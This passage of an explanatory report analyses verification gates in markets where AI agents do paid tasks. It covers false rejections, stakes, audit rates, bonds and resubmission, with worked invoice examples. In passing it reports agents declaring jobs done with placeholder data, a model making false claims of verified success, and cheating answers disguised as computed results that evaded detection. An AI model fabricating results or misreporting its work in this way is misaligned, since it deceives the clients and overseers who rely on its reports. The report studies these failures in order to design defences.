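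| Repair a plotting library | A ban on editing a folder where edits were allowed | 4 of 4 |

The models could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests did not reveal these faults. For eight of the 16 programs, the model had tried only solutions that happened to satisfy the mistaken condition. For the other eight, it had never seen a complete valid solution pass, and said so in its final message. Those eight programs rejected all 72 valid solutions they received.

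Yin and colleagues chose the 16 programs to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is. The programs also evaluated benchmark tasks rather than paid jobs. But a client that asks a language model to write its gate would risk the same mistakes.

### Work the gate cannot read

A gate can also reject sound work because of its packaging. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined benchmark results and sorted the graders' rules by what they protect. Critical rules protect the result, process rules protect the required method, and administrative rules protect the packaging. For example, if a file lacks a required field name, an administrative rule can set the score to zero even if the answer in the file is correct.

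Their system can upgrade a run that failed because of formatting. It checks whether the instructions required the format and whether the values match the reference answer apart from formatting. It does not upgrade a run with a proven false claim of success.

Five agents each attempted 97 tasks whose graders could be rerun. No run earned an upgrade, because every candidate also had wrong values. A formatting complaint therefore does not always mean that a gate has rejected good work. The graders did reject some good work, since rerunning them turned one or two recorded failures per agent into passes.

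Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, report a larger loss from unreadable output. They simulated an office workflow in which one agent turns a user's request into a list of requirements, other agents propose settings, and a program checks the final decision against the list. Three of 36 ordinary tasks stopped when the program could not read the list because the model, gpt-oss-20b, had written a header in a form that the parsing rules did not cover. Five more stopped when the program discarded every item on the list.

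It is unclear whether the three unreadable lists were correct. But the same model met all the user's requirements in 35 of the 36 tasks when it used a simpler format with no check, compared with 23 when it used the checked lists. The eight stopped tasks probably explain most of the difference.

### Refusals and lost results

Chen and colleagues then tested a stricter gate on the requirement lists. It checks a list before the other agents begin, rather than finished work, but its results show why a refusal rate can exaggerate the harm to good work. The gate requires each mandatory item to quote a sentence from the request that contains a word such as "must", and it requires the list to cover every such sentence.

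The gate refused 46, 22 or 11 percent of ordinary requests, depending on which model wrote the list. Chen and colleagues knew how each request had ended without the gate, so they could tell what each refusal changed.

| Model | Requests | Refused | Would have broken a requirement | Would have stopped or failed anyway | Good results lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 22 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
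| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only five of the 34 refusals lost a good result, while 16 prevented a bad one. The false-rejection rate, β, should count only requests that would have ended well without the gate. It was 19 percent for Qwen (4 of 21), zero for gemma (0 of 28) and 4 percent for gpt-oss (1 of 23). Because gemma had only 28 such requests, its true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

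Most of Qwen's problems came from its lists, which often recorded a user's preference as a mandatory requirement. A rule against this was among the reasons for 20 of Qwen's 22 refusals. The programs in *VerifierBench* made a similar mistake by turning optional details into conditions.

In a separate comparison without the stricter gate, the researchers replaced Qwen's lists with correct ones. This raised the number of ordinary requests that ended well from 21 to 29 of 48 and cut the number that broke a requirement from seven to zero. The tasks were small and synthetic, with two requirements each, so the gain on real jobs could be quite different.

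### The price of a rejection

In the invoice job, the client pays 10 and the reliable agent spends 7. Suppose the agent's work always conforms. Each acceptance earns it 3 and each rejection costs it 7, so it needs more than two accepted jobs to recover from one mistake by the gate. Its average profit per job is

10(1 − β) − 7 = 3 − 10β

Some markets also require a stake, S, which the worker loses if the gate rejects its submission as a violation. If every false rejection also takes the stake, the average profit falls to

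3 − β(10 + S)

The table applies these formulas to false-rejection rates from earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues tested the software verifiers, and the retail and airline results come from the customer-service gate that Zhang and colleagues studied.

| Gate | β | Profit with no stake | Profit with a stake of 10 | Chance of 20 good jobs with no rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false rejections | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 100% |
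| Software verifiers | 6.6% | 2.34 | 1.68 | 26% |
| Retail gate | 17.4% | 1.26 | −0.48 | 2% |
| Airline gate | 41% | −1.12 | −5.24 | less than 0.01% |

With the retail gate, an agent that never does bad work keeps less than half of its margin. If it also loses a stake of 10 with each rejection, a false rejection costs it 17, nearly the profit from six jobs, and it loses money on average. The airline figure is much less certain because it comes from only 17 conforming episodes.

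If the market counts missing verdicts as rejections, the software verifiers' β is about 19 percent and the profit without a stake falls to 1.1.

The highest β that an agent can tolerate depends on its margin, so false rejections do the most damage to agents that spend the most on their work. The reliable agent breaks even at a β of 30 percent without a stake and 15 percent with a stake of 10. An agent that spends 9 on the same job, perhaps because it checks its matches twice, breaks even at 10 percent without a stake and 5 percent with one.

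Even a low false rejection rate (β) can spoil a reliable agent's record. If β is 6.6 percent, about three in four reliable agents would have at least one false rejection in 20 good jobs. A market that bans agents after one rejection would lose all of those agents, and one that bans them after two would still lose about 38 percent of its reliable agents.

These chances assume that each job carries an independent 6.6 percent risk. *VerifierBench* suggests another pattern, in which most gates accept good work and a few reject everything. If 6.6 percent of clients had a gate that always rejected, an agent that did all 20 jobs for one client would usually have no rejections, but if it chose one of those clients, it would spend 140 units and receive nothing. The average profit is the same under both patterns, but a small agent may not survive a loss that large. It can limit the risk by waiting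 for a new client to pay for one job before starting a second.

### When it pays to take part

Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, give a more general condition for taking part. They study programmes that reward people with NFTs (unique digital tokens) for actions such as finishing a course or attending an event. The reward pays out after a waiting period, during which the issuer checks claims at random. A genuine participant has reason to take part only if

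q^T × (1 − aη)^T × R ≥ k

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the value of the reward.
- k is what the participant spends on doing the task and using a legitimate account.
- T is the number of periods before the reward pays out.
- q is the chance that a genuine participant stays eligible from one period to the next.
- a is the chance that the issuer checks a particular claim in a given period.
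- η (the Greek letter eta) is the chance that a check wrongly rejects a genuine claim.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of receiving it. η is the false-rejection rate, written as β in the invoice job. Javarone and colleagues instead use β for the chance that a fraudulent claim escapes detection in one period.

T, a and q all equal 1 when there is a single check that always takes place and no risk of losing eligibility. The condition for the invoice job is then 10(1 − β) ≥ 7, so β can be at most 30 percent, as before.

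The exponent T matters when one payment depends on several checks. At a β of 6.6 percent, the agent's average profit on the invoice job falls from 2.34 with one check to 0.61 with four, and becomes a loss of 0.36 with six. If the market makes each of the four checks only half the time, the average profit is 1.74. If each period also carried a 2 percent risk of losing eligibility, the profit with four certain checks would fall to almost nothing. These calculations assume that errors in the checks are independent and that the agent pays all its costs at the start.

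The condition has no term for a stake. In the model, a participant caught making fraudulent claims pays a penalty, but a genuine participant who fails a check loses only the reward. A task market that takes stakes needs an extra term. For one possible check, the condition becomes

(1 − aβ)R − aβS ≥ k

In the invoice job with a stake of 10, this requires aβ to be at most 0.15. The agent can tolerate a β of 15 percent if the market checks every submission, or 30 percent if it checks half, though the market will then catch fewer cheats.

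Javarone and colleagues left false rejections out when they calculated the best mix of waiting and checking. Their main results assume that checks do not reduce genuine participants' rewards, which makes frequent checks look better than they may be. In one numerical example with cheap checks, the best policy is to check every claim in every period and pay after about 1.5 periods. A genuine participant can then expect about 93 of a reward worth 100. If the checks had the retail gate's β of 17.4 percent, the expected reward would fall to about 70.

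In that example a genuine participant spends only 30, so taking part would still be profitable. But the invoice agent's margin is only 30 percent of the fee, and a loss of that size would eliminate it.

To be useful, a check in this model must have a higher d than β. As the two rates get closer, the issuer must rely more on genuine participants being more willing to wait than others.

### Higher prices and a worse pool of workers

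A reliable agent that loses money to false rejections can raise its price or leave the market. To keep an average profit of 3 on the invoice job, it has to charge 10/(1 − β), which is 10.71 at the software verifiers' error rate and 12.11 at the retail gate's. If it also risks a stake of 10, it has to charge 14.21 under the retail gate. Clients who pay these prices cover the cost of the gate's mistakes, even though the gate's fee may be less than a cent.

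A higher price also increases the reward for cheating. The retail gate accepted 39.4 percent of bad work, so an adversarial agent with no stake would earn an average of 3.94 per attempt at a price of 10 and 4.77 at a price of 12.11.

If clients won't pay more, some reliable agents may leave the market. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* describes how such departures can spread. Its model builds on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers can't see the quality of what they buy. Because good and bad agents post the same advertisements, clients pay all of them according to average quality.

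If a reliable agent could earn more than that payment elsewhere, it leaves. Average quality then falls and clients offer less, which can drive out the next-best agents. With many levels of quality, this can continue until only the worst agents remain. Reliable agents can also stay but stop spending on reliability.

The paper illustrates this second process with a simulation in which half of the agents have invested in reliability at the start. Without verification, almost none still do so after a few rounds, and the chance that a client gets correct work falls to 55 percent. When a system of tests and reputation makes false claims cost 1.5 times what they gain, the chance of correct work stays near 92 percent, and 58 percent of the agents invest.

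The simulation uses no language models or other real agents. The paper sets the two success rates, 55 and 92 percent, in advance and assumes a perfect way to tell whether work is correct. The results show that the model behaves as its proofs predict, but they don't show how fast a real market would decline.

The model is about quality that clients can't see, and it contains no gate that rejects good work. It does include a cost that reliable agents pay to prove their quality, and false rejections could be counted as part of that cost. Let g be the extra income that an agent earns once clients know it is reliable, c the cost of proving it, and κ (kappa) the cost of becoming reliable. An agent will invest only if

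κ ≤ g − c

Suppose proven reliability is worth 3 per job to an agent. If false rejections cost the agent 1.74 per job, as with the retail gate, it will spend at most 1.26 per job on being reliable. If they cost more than 3, it won't seek verification, and clients will again be unable to tell it from unreliable agents.

Departures can undo a gate's benefit, as an invented market shows. A hundred agents each submit one invoice job at a price of 10. Twenty are adversarial, and the other 80 are reliable agents who always do conforming work. Half of the reliable agents spend 7 per job and the other half spend 8.50. Under the retail gate, the average payment for conforming work is 8.26, so the agents who spend 8.50 lose money and leave.

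| | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Bad share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Gate, all agents stay | 66 | 8 | 11% |
| Gate, costlier agents leave | 33 | 8 | 19% |

The gate still prevents payment for 12 bad submissions. But once the costlier agents have left, accepted work is almost as likely to be bad as it was without a gate, and there is less than half as much good work.

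If clients respond by cutting the price to 8, the remaining reliable agents can expect only 6.61 and will leave too, while an adversarial agent would still make about 3.15 per attempt. A price of about 10.30 from the start would have kept the costlier agents. The outcome depends heavily on whether clients notice why reliable agents are leaving. A client that sees only the falling quality may make the gate stricter, which would drive out more of these agents.

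### Testing the gate on known-good work

The easiest fix is to run at least one complete good submission through the gate before the job opens. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, this test would have exposed the programs behind about 88 to 96 percent of false rejections, because a program that rejects everything would fail it. The client would still have to repair those programs, and the repaired versions could contain other mistakes.

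Testing a gate on one correct solution is not enough, because the gate may accept only the solution its author had in mind. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each of the gate's conditions to the task's requirements and then changing details that the task leaves open. Their own test set followed this principle, with 840 cosmetic variants of correct solutions and 504 that used a different method or path.

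For the invoice job, the client could match 20 invoices by hand and prepare several versions of the result, for example with the rows in a different order, extra spaces in the payment references, or one payment covering two invoices. If the terms allow these differences, the gate should accept every version. If it rejects one, the client must correct the gate or add the missing requirement to the terms before any worker spends money.

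A gate can be more flexible without letting in more bad work. For a repair to Django, a popular web framework, Yin and colleagues found that a checking program could allow legitimate changes to source files without accepting the violations they tested.

The client also needs to reserve time and money for this test. GPT-6 Astra sent out some programs untested because it had used all 20 of its permitted test runs while exploring the task. If a test can't run, the condition remains unresolved, so the client shouldn't treat it as a pass or as evidence of bad work. Yin and colleagues did not measure how much these steps would improve a gate, but testing on good work costs little compared with the 7 an agent loses on every rejected job.

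### Letting workers resubmit

Letting agents correct and resubmit their work can save work that failed for a minor reason. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses a similar process to prepare software for testing computer-use agents. One agent installs a program, loads realistic data and collects screenshots and logs as evidence. A second agent checks this evidence against a list of requirements and reports any problems, which the first agent then fixes.

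They also had a separate model audit each attempt at difficult computer tasks, where agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished. The auditor's feedback on what remained to be done raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 11.5 to 14.0 percent. This modest gain came from finishing incomplete work rather than getting good work accepted after a gate had rejected it. But it suggests that a rejection with a reason can be more useful than one without.

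How much resubmission helps a reliable agent depends on why the gate wrongly rejected its work. If the retail gate's mistakes were independent across attempts, one free second attempt would cut β from 17.4 to 3.0 percent and raise the agent's average profit from 1.26 to 2.70. If the gate always rejects a permitted format or method, resubmitting the same work will not help. Several rejections in a row for workers with good records are therefore a reason to retest the gate.

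Unlimited retries would help dishonest agents as well as honest ones. If agents got one free retry and the gate's mistakes were independent between attempts, the retail gate's detection rate would fall from 60.6 to 36.7 percent, and an adversarial agent's average income would rise from 3.94 to 6.33.

The market can avoid much of this by limiting the retry to the fault the gate flagged. If the invoice table has the wrong column headings, the worker may correct the headings but not the matches. A program can compare the two versions and confirm that no invoice number, payment reference or amount has changed, so an adversarial agent can't use the retry to guess again at the answers.

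Repairing a submission is also safer for a reliable agent than redoing the job. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. An agent forced to start over because of a formatting error could therefore replace a good result with a worse one. Formal appeals can also correct a false rejection, but they usually take longer than a repair.

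### Telling unreadable work from dishonest work

A gate that treats an unreadable file the same as an invented result will penalize some workers for clerical mistakes. The task's terms can instead set a different consequence for each finding.

| Finding | Example from the invoice job | Payment | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | The column headings are wrong | Held while the worker repairs the file | Returned |
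| Check could not run | The evaluator's bank records are missing | Held until the check can run | Returned |
| Unfinished, and reported as such | The worker lists 40 invoices it did not match | Reduced or refused, as the terms provide | Returned |
| Dishonest | The worker invents payments that do not exist | Refused | Lost |

Unfinished work can look dishonest when the worker doesn't disclose it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that agents sometimes used placeholder data and declared the job done. A gate could easily classify this as fabrication. The researchers suspect that the agents had lost track of their instructions after hundreds of thousands of tokens. When they told the agents to reread the requirements and complete anything they had skipped, the agents corrected many of the omissions. A client shouldn't pay for placeholder data, but asking the worker to finish the job could be fairer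 than taking its stake at once.

False claims of success also vary in seriousness. Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders to confirm that a run had failed before calling the agent's claim false, and found 55 false claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 26 of them, the agent had reported the work as verified despite a concrete defect, such as a missing file. The other 29 were mostly overstatements, such as claiming that every check had passed when the agent's own numbers were below the required level. A false report doesn't prove that the agent knew it was false, so the terms should state which false claims cost a worker its stake.

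The market can also demand stronger evidence for a penalty than for a refusal to pay. In their test for unearned answers, Sediqin and colleagues traced each answer value to its source. In unclear cases, they accused an agent only if at least two of three AI votes supported the charge, and they cleared the agent if the task allowed a direct answer. They later checked by hand all 63 accusations made against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol and confirmed them all.

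Because of this caution, the test misses some cheating. When the researchers planted correct answers that no computation had produced, the test caught 36 of 38. When they had a program write the planted answer so that it looked computed, the test caught only 2 of 45. The market can still refuse to pay for such work if another check finds a fault, but it would have weak grounds for taking the stake.

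Separate standards for refusing payment and taking the stake could make the invoice agent profitable. If the retail gate still wrongly refused payment for 17.4 percent of good work, but took the stake of 10 in only one in ten of those refusals, the agent would make an average profit of 1.09 instead of a loss of 0.48.

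## Setting audit rates and penalties

Refusing payment does not stop cheating if the gate misses some of it. Under the retail gate from the customer-service test, invented invoice tables would still earn an average of 3.94 per attempt. Requiring a stake can remove this profit, but the operator then has to decide how large a stake to require and how much of the work to check.

### When a worthless submission stops paying

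Suppose a job pays p. The market checks a random share a of submissions and accepts the rest. Checks catch a share d of the bad work they cover. An agent whose submission is rejected loses both the fee and its stake, S. An adversarial agent submits worthless work that cost it nothing to make.

The market catches this submission with probability ad, and the agent loses S. Otherwise the agent receives p. Its average profit is

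(1 − ad)p − adS

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that

S > p(1 − ad)/(ad)

This condition is equivalent to ad(p + S) > p. The chance that the market catches the agent, multiplied by the total of the fee and stake it would lose, must exceed the fee.

The retail gate's measured detection rate, d, was 60.6 percent. For the invoice job, which pays 10, the stake needed to deter cheating must exceed 6.5 if the market checks all work and about 155 if it checks a tenth of it. Without a stake, the market would have to check all work and catch every violation to deter an agent that can cheat at no cost.

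The relevant detection rate, d, is the rate for the most capable cheats, not the average. The retail gate caught only 24 percent of bad work from the two strongest models. If adversarial agents evaded it equally well, the stake needed to deter them would be about 32, even if the gate checked every submission. With a stake of 6.5, they would still earn about 6 per attempt on average.

### What deterrence costs a reliable agent

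A reliable agent can lose the same stake when the gate makes a mistake. If its work always conforms, it faces a false rejection with probability aβ. Its average loss per job is

aβ(p + S)

At the smallest stake that deters cheating, p + S equals p/(ad), so the loss becomes

aβ × p/(ad) = βp/d

The audit rate doesn't change the reliable agent's average loss from false rejections. If the market checks less often, the agent suffers fewer false rejections, but each one costs it proportionally more. With the retail gate's β of 17.4 percent, the average loss is 2.87 per job, which leaves 0.13 of the agent's margin of 3.

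This is an original derivation rather than a published result, and it rests on four main assumptions:

- Agents are risk-neutral, which means they care only about average profit.
- Cheating costs nothing.
- Every rejection takes the whole stake.
- The market checks all workers at the same rate.

Reliable agents lose somewhat less if cheating costs the cheater something. For instance, if an invented table cost 2 to produce, a smaller stake would deter cheating, and the reliable agent would lose 2.30 per job instead of 2.87.

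The formula also lets us compare gates. The table does this for the invoice job, using error rates from earlier experiments and from the illustrative panels of three independent judges.

| Gate | d | β | Stake needed with full checking | Reliable agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail gate | 60.6% | 17.4% | 6.5 | 2.87 |
| Software verifiers | 50.6% | 6.6% | 9.8 | 1.30 |
| Ghosh's fixed rules | 49% | 2.5% | 10.4 | 0.51 |
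| Three judges, majority rejects | 50% | 2.8% | 10.0 | 0.56 |
| Three judges, one vote rejects | 87.5% | 27.1% | 1.4 | 3.10 |

The last panel catches the most bad work and needs the smallest stake, but it costs the reliable agent more than its entire margin. Ghosh's rules miss half of the cheats, yet they could deter cheating at about a sixth of the retail gate's cost to reliable agents. A larger stake can make up for a low detection rate, but it increases the harm from false rejections. A low d also still puts clients at risk, because more bad work gets through if some agents cheat anyway.

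### Why rare checks need more capital

The audit rate cancels out only in the average loss. Large, rare losses are harder to survive than small, frequent ones, so rare checks with high stakes are worse for agents that are cautious or have little money.

The agent in the table has 200 units of capital and values money logarithmically, so it dislikes losing half its capital as much as it likes doubling it. The last column gives the certain gain or loss per job that this agent would consider as good as taking the job.

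| Share checked | Stake | Chance of a false rejection | Fee and stake lost | Average loss | Value to the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 17.4% | 16.5 | 2.87 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 23 | 8.7% | 33 | 2.87 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 155 | 1.74% | 165 | 2.87 | −2.83 |
| 1% | 1,640 | 0.17% | 1,650 | 2.87 | Cannot afford the stake |

A risk-neutral agent would make an average profit of 0.13 in every row. The cautious agent would barely accept the job with full checking and would refuse it at the lower audit rates. At a 10 percent audit rate, a false rejection costs it 162, including the 7 it spent on the work, which would take 54 paid jobs to recover. It also has to lock up the stake until the market settles the job, so running ten jobs at once would require 65 units with full checking and 1,550 at a 10 percent audit rate.

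Rare checks look better if the market requires stronger evidence to take a stake than to refuse payment. Suppose the gate takes the stake from every cheat it catches but from only one in ten of the reliable agents it wrongly rejects. The average loss from false rejections then falls from 2.87 to 1.85 with full checking and to 0.44 with a tenth checked. Most of the remaining loss under full checking comes from refused fees, which become rarer as the audit rate falls. This is optimistic, because a stricter standard will probably also let some cheats keep their stakes.

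### Who bears the cost of a wrongful penalty

An operator may prefer rare checks and severe penalties even when this combination is bad for reliable agents. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) explain why in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, using a model of decisions such as loan approvals, where applicants can either improve their position or fake an improvement.

In one example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, while overstating assets costs 0.2. An applicant caught overstating assets loses 2, which includes the loan and the penalty. With a 5 percent chance of detection, overstating has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant overstates. At 40 percent, the expected cost is 1, so the applicant earns the credential. A 5 percent chance of losing 16 would deter the applicant equally well, because only the product of the chance and the loss matters.

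The firm in the model loses some accuracy when it wrongly flags a good applicant, but it doesn't bear the harm that the penalty causes. It can keep the same deterrence by raising the penalty and checking less often. This saves money and produces fewer wrongful flags, so the firm chooses the largest penalty allowed. A planner that counts the harm to honest applicants would check more and penalize less, as long as doubling a penalty more than doubles the harm. In the paper's worked example, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much applicants gain by faking, so if that gain rises, the planner checks more often.

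Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also warn that once checks deter faking, further checks only flag more honest applicants, who may eventually stop applying. These results are theoretical, supported by simulations rather than data from real institutions.

The operator of a task market has a similar incentive if it pays for the checks while workers bear the wrongful penalties. The incentive is stronger if it also keeps the lost stakes. One safeguard is to set the stake first, at an amount that reliable agents can afford to lose, and then calculate the audit rate it requires:

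a > p/[d(p + S)]

With the retail gate, the market would need to check about 83 percent of invoice jobs if the stake were 10, and about 28 percent if it were 50.

### Full checks against 10 percent checks

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) simulated how workers might respond to different audit rates. AME is a proposed system for sharing revenue from AI-generated images. It pays outside providers for computing, and they can save money by skipping some of the work.

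The simulation had 100 software agents that learned over 500 rounds whether honesty or cheating paid better.

| Rules | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No checks, stakes or reputation | 1.2% |
| 10% of work checked, with stakes | 89.1% |
| 10% of work checked, with stakes and reputation | 95.7% |
| All work checked, with stakes | 98.8% |

At the end of the simulation, agents still chose at random about 2.4 percent of the time. This alone would make agents that had learned to cheat act honestly 1.2 percent of the time, and those that had learned to be honest do so 98.8 percent of the time. Full checking therefore worked about as well as the simulation allowed. Adding reputation to a 10 percent audit rate had about the same effect as raising the rate to 14 percent, although workers that can return under a new identity may escape the reputation penalty.

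The simulation assumes that checks never fail honest work, so it understates how much full checking would cost honest workers. Shi and colleagues recommend a stake of seven times the fee when the market checks 10 percent of the work, or 70 for a job that pays 10. If checks failed honest work at the retail gate's rate (β), this stake would cost an honest worker an average of 1.39 per job with 10 percent checking and 13.92 with full checking. A market that checks everything therefore needs a much smaller stake.

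Their formula for the minimum stake also covers a narrower case than the deterrence condition above, because it only considers whether a provider that is able to do the work will prefer to do it. With their average costs, honest work on a job that pays 10 costs 6 and earns 4, while cheating costs 1.2. If the market checks a tenth of the work and reputation has no effect, a stake of 38 makes the two options equally profitable.

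But an agent that can't do the work would still earn 4 by cheating. Even with a stake of 70, it would earn 0.80. Keeping it out of the market would take a stake above 78. An open market needs a stake that high because it attracts agents that never intended to do the work.

The recommended stake may also be less safe than it first appears. It deterred cheating in over 99.9 percent of random scenarios in one calculation, but in about 96 percent in another with the effective audit rate lowered to about 8 percent. At audit rates below 5 percent, even a stake of 15 times the fee deterred cheating in fewer than 99 percent of scenarios.

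### Repeated cheating and workers' records

A stake that deters one act of cheating may not deter repeated cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study providers that promise to run a particular AI model but can save money by running a cheaper one. The provider receives its fee on delivery. If a random check later catches it cheating, it can lose part of its stake but keeps the fee.

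If each penalty takes 20 percent of whatever stake remains, a provider that starts with 100 loses 20 the first time, 16 the second and 12.80 the third. The penalty shrinks while the saving from cheating stays the same. To deter a provider that cheats on every query, the initial expected penalty must therefore be larger than the saving by a factor of

1 + δca/(1 − δ)

Here c is the share of the stake taken and a is again the audit rate. The discount factor δ measures how much the provider values the next day's business, which it discounts mainly because it may have left the market by then. If δ is 0.95, the audit rate is 1 percent and each penalty takes 20 percent of the stake, the expected penalty has to be only 3.8 percent larger than the saving. With the same δ, an audit rate of 20 percent and a penalty of half the stake, it has to be 2.9 times as large as the saving.

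Shang and colleagues estimate that providers could gain 1.5 to 8 percent by cheating on three existing protocols. The estimate appears to assume stakes just large enough to deter a single act of cheating, but the paper puts stakes at 1,000 or more times the reward for a query, which suggests that real stakes are larger. Even if a market checked only 0.5 percent of the work and took 10 percent of the stake, the expected penalty would be half a reward. Cheating saves at most 0.4 of a reward, so a persistent cheat would lose money. It is therefore doubtful that these protocols have the weakness found in the model.

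Taking the whole stake after one failed check would remove the problem. In the simulations, this turned every type of cheating into a heavy loss. But existing systems avoid it because their checks are sometimes wrong. An honest provider could lose its whole stake over a single rounding difference between machines. If the same fault affected many providers at once, the market could lose them all.

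Shang and colleagues instead propose making both checks and penalties depend on a provider's record. Signs of trouble, such as unusual outputs or response times, raise its audit rate. With their suggested settings, a new provider loses 21.5 percent of its stake the first time it fails a check and half of the remainder the next time. The stake stays at risk for 200 days after the provider asks to withdraw it, so the provider can't cheat and leave at once. In one calculation, checking suspicious providers more often cut the audit rate needed for everyone else from 37 to 14.5 percent.

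Targeted checks also reduce the cost to reliable agents. If the market checks reliable agents at rate r and cheats at rate t, the average loss of βp/d becomes

(r/t) × βp/d

If cheats are twice as likely to face a check, the invoice agent's loss under the retail gate falls from 2.87 to 1.44. This works only if the warning signs used to decide whom to check point to cheats. If honest agents with unusual methods look suspicious, they will face more checks and lose more.

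The proposed penalty rule treats one failed check as proof of cheating, and no number of later successes can lower the provider's penalty rate. An honest provider that fails one check by mistake would therefore face the maximum penalty from then on. A market that uses providers' records of passed and failed checks should let those records recover. It can also avoid the shrinking-stake problem by requiring a new stake for each job.

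### Checking larger claims more often

An operator can also base the audit rate on how much the worker claims to have done. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest a few of them. They look for the least retesting that makes honesty each student's best choice.

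In the invoice job, a worker could report the share of the 500 invoices it had matched and receive the same share of the fee. The method sets a floor and pays that amount, without a check, to everyone who reports the floor or less. For higher reports, the chance of a check is

(reported share − floor)/(reported share + penalty)

The penalty is a share of the full fee. A worker whose report proves false loses its pay and also pays this penalty. The table shows the chance of a check, with a minimum of 20 percent.

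| Reported share | No extra penalty | Penalty equal to the full fee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |

A worker that has done nothing earns an average of 2 whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. If checks are always correct, truthful workers never lose money to them. Meir and colleagues prove that no other method with these two properties can both use fewer checks and reduce the overpayment caused by the floor.

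Audit rates can be quite low. In a calculation based on the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, checking 20 percent of students would keep the average overstatement of grades below 5 percent. In a tax example, checking 14.6 percent of people leaves an average error of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither calculation uses a penalty beyond losing the grade or tax relief.

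A task market would probably need more checks. Most reliable agents finish the whole job, so their reports would be near 100 percent rather than spread around the middle like exam scores. With a floor of 5 percent and no extra penalty, the market would have to check 95 percent of those reports. The floor is also risky in an open market, because an adversarial agent could take many jobs, do nothing and collect the floor each time. If the operator removes the floor and checks are always correct, the audit rate for a fully completed job is p/(p + S), as under the deterrence condition.

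The method fails when checks make mistakes. Meir and colleagues offer other methods for this case, but these protect truthful workers only on average. In the simplest, the chance of a check equals the share of the work reported as done. A worker that truthfully reports 80 percent receives 105 percent of the fee if the market doesn't check it. If the market does, the worker receives twice the measured share minus 75 percentage points. That is 85 percent of the fee if the check is accurate, but 25 percent if it mistakenly finds only half the work done. The worker's average pay is 89 percent of the fee as long as the checks' errors average out to zero, and they don't when a gate wrongly rejects good work.

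### Bonds that compensate the client

A stake deters cheating but may not compensate a client that has already been harmed. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a bond that pays the client after a proven violation. The bond doesn't block payment at delivery, so it could replace outright rejection for some jobs.

An agent's provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as "email only the people on this list", and deposits a reserve. In one example, the provider pays the client 0.1 units of the cryptocurrency ether for each violation, from a reserve of 1. During the job, software records the agent's actions and commits fingerprints of the record to a blockchain. A client that suspects a violation files a claim and posts a small bond. If an independent verifier confirms the claim, the client receives the payout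 and gets its bond back. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond. A provider that fails to supply a matching record within three days loses the claim.

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs from three agent benchmarks. The rules found a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7 percent of clean runs. When the agents' software recorded permissions and other details in a structured form, these figures rose to 79.8 and 7.4 percent. In one false alarm, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The address was not on the structured list of recipients, so the rule treated the email as a violation.

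Detection rates varied widely, which the overall rate doesn't show. With the better records, the rules caught 60 percent of violating runs in customer service and 93 percent of successful attacks that had planted instructions in an agent's material. For two of the benchmarks, three language models labeled the runs by majority vote, and their labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

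The same arithmetic applies to the payout. A worker that cheats on the invoice job would keep its fee of 10, so the expected payout has to exceed that. At a detection rate of 79.8 percent, the payout must exceed 12.5 if clients report every violation and about 25 if they report half. If clients filed claims on every job, reliable agents would lose an average of 0.93 per job to false alarms, compared with 1.05 with the original records. The better records caused slightly more false alarms but improved detection enough to allow a smaller payout. Reliable agents would lose even less if clients complained more often about bad work than about good work.

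Clients also need a reason not to file claims against good work. If 7.4 percent of such claims succeed by mistake, the client's bond must be at least 8 percent of the payout, or 1.6 for a payout of 20, to make these claims unprofitable on average. A client that can predict which good work will trigger a false alarm could still profit.

Hua and colleagues don't model how large payouts and reserves should be. A reserve may run out before it has paid every client. A dishonest provider could hire its own agent, make it break the promise and collect the reserve before real clients file claims.

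### Claims that workers choose to back

A market could let workers choose which of their claims to back with money, instead of requiring a stake for every job. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) found that staked claims limited deceptive selling in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. This supports the idea, but the effect could be quite different in a task market because the experiment used human participants and advertised goods rather than completed jobs.

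In the invoice job, a worker might stake 10 on the claim that it checked every match against the bank records. The client pays a bonus if the claim passes a check. With the retail gate's error rates, a truthful worker would profit from staking if the bonus exceeded 2.11, because it would earn the bonus 82.6 percent of the time and lose the stake 17.4 percent of the time. A worker making a false claim would profit only if the bonus exceeded 15.38. Any bonus between these amounts would encourage only truthful claims.

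A reliable agent with little capital could work without posting a stake and receive the ordinary fee. An adversarial agent could do the same, so the client would still need some protection on unstaked work, such as a lower price or a cheap basic check.

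## Deciding who runs the gate, its deadlines and its appeals

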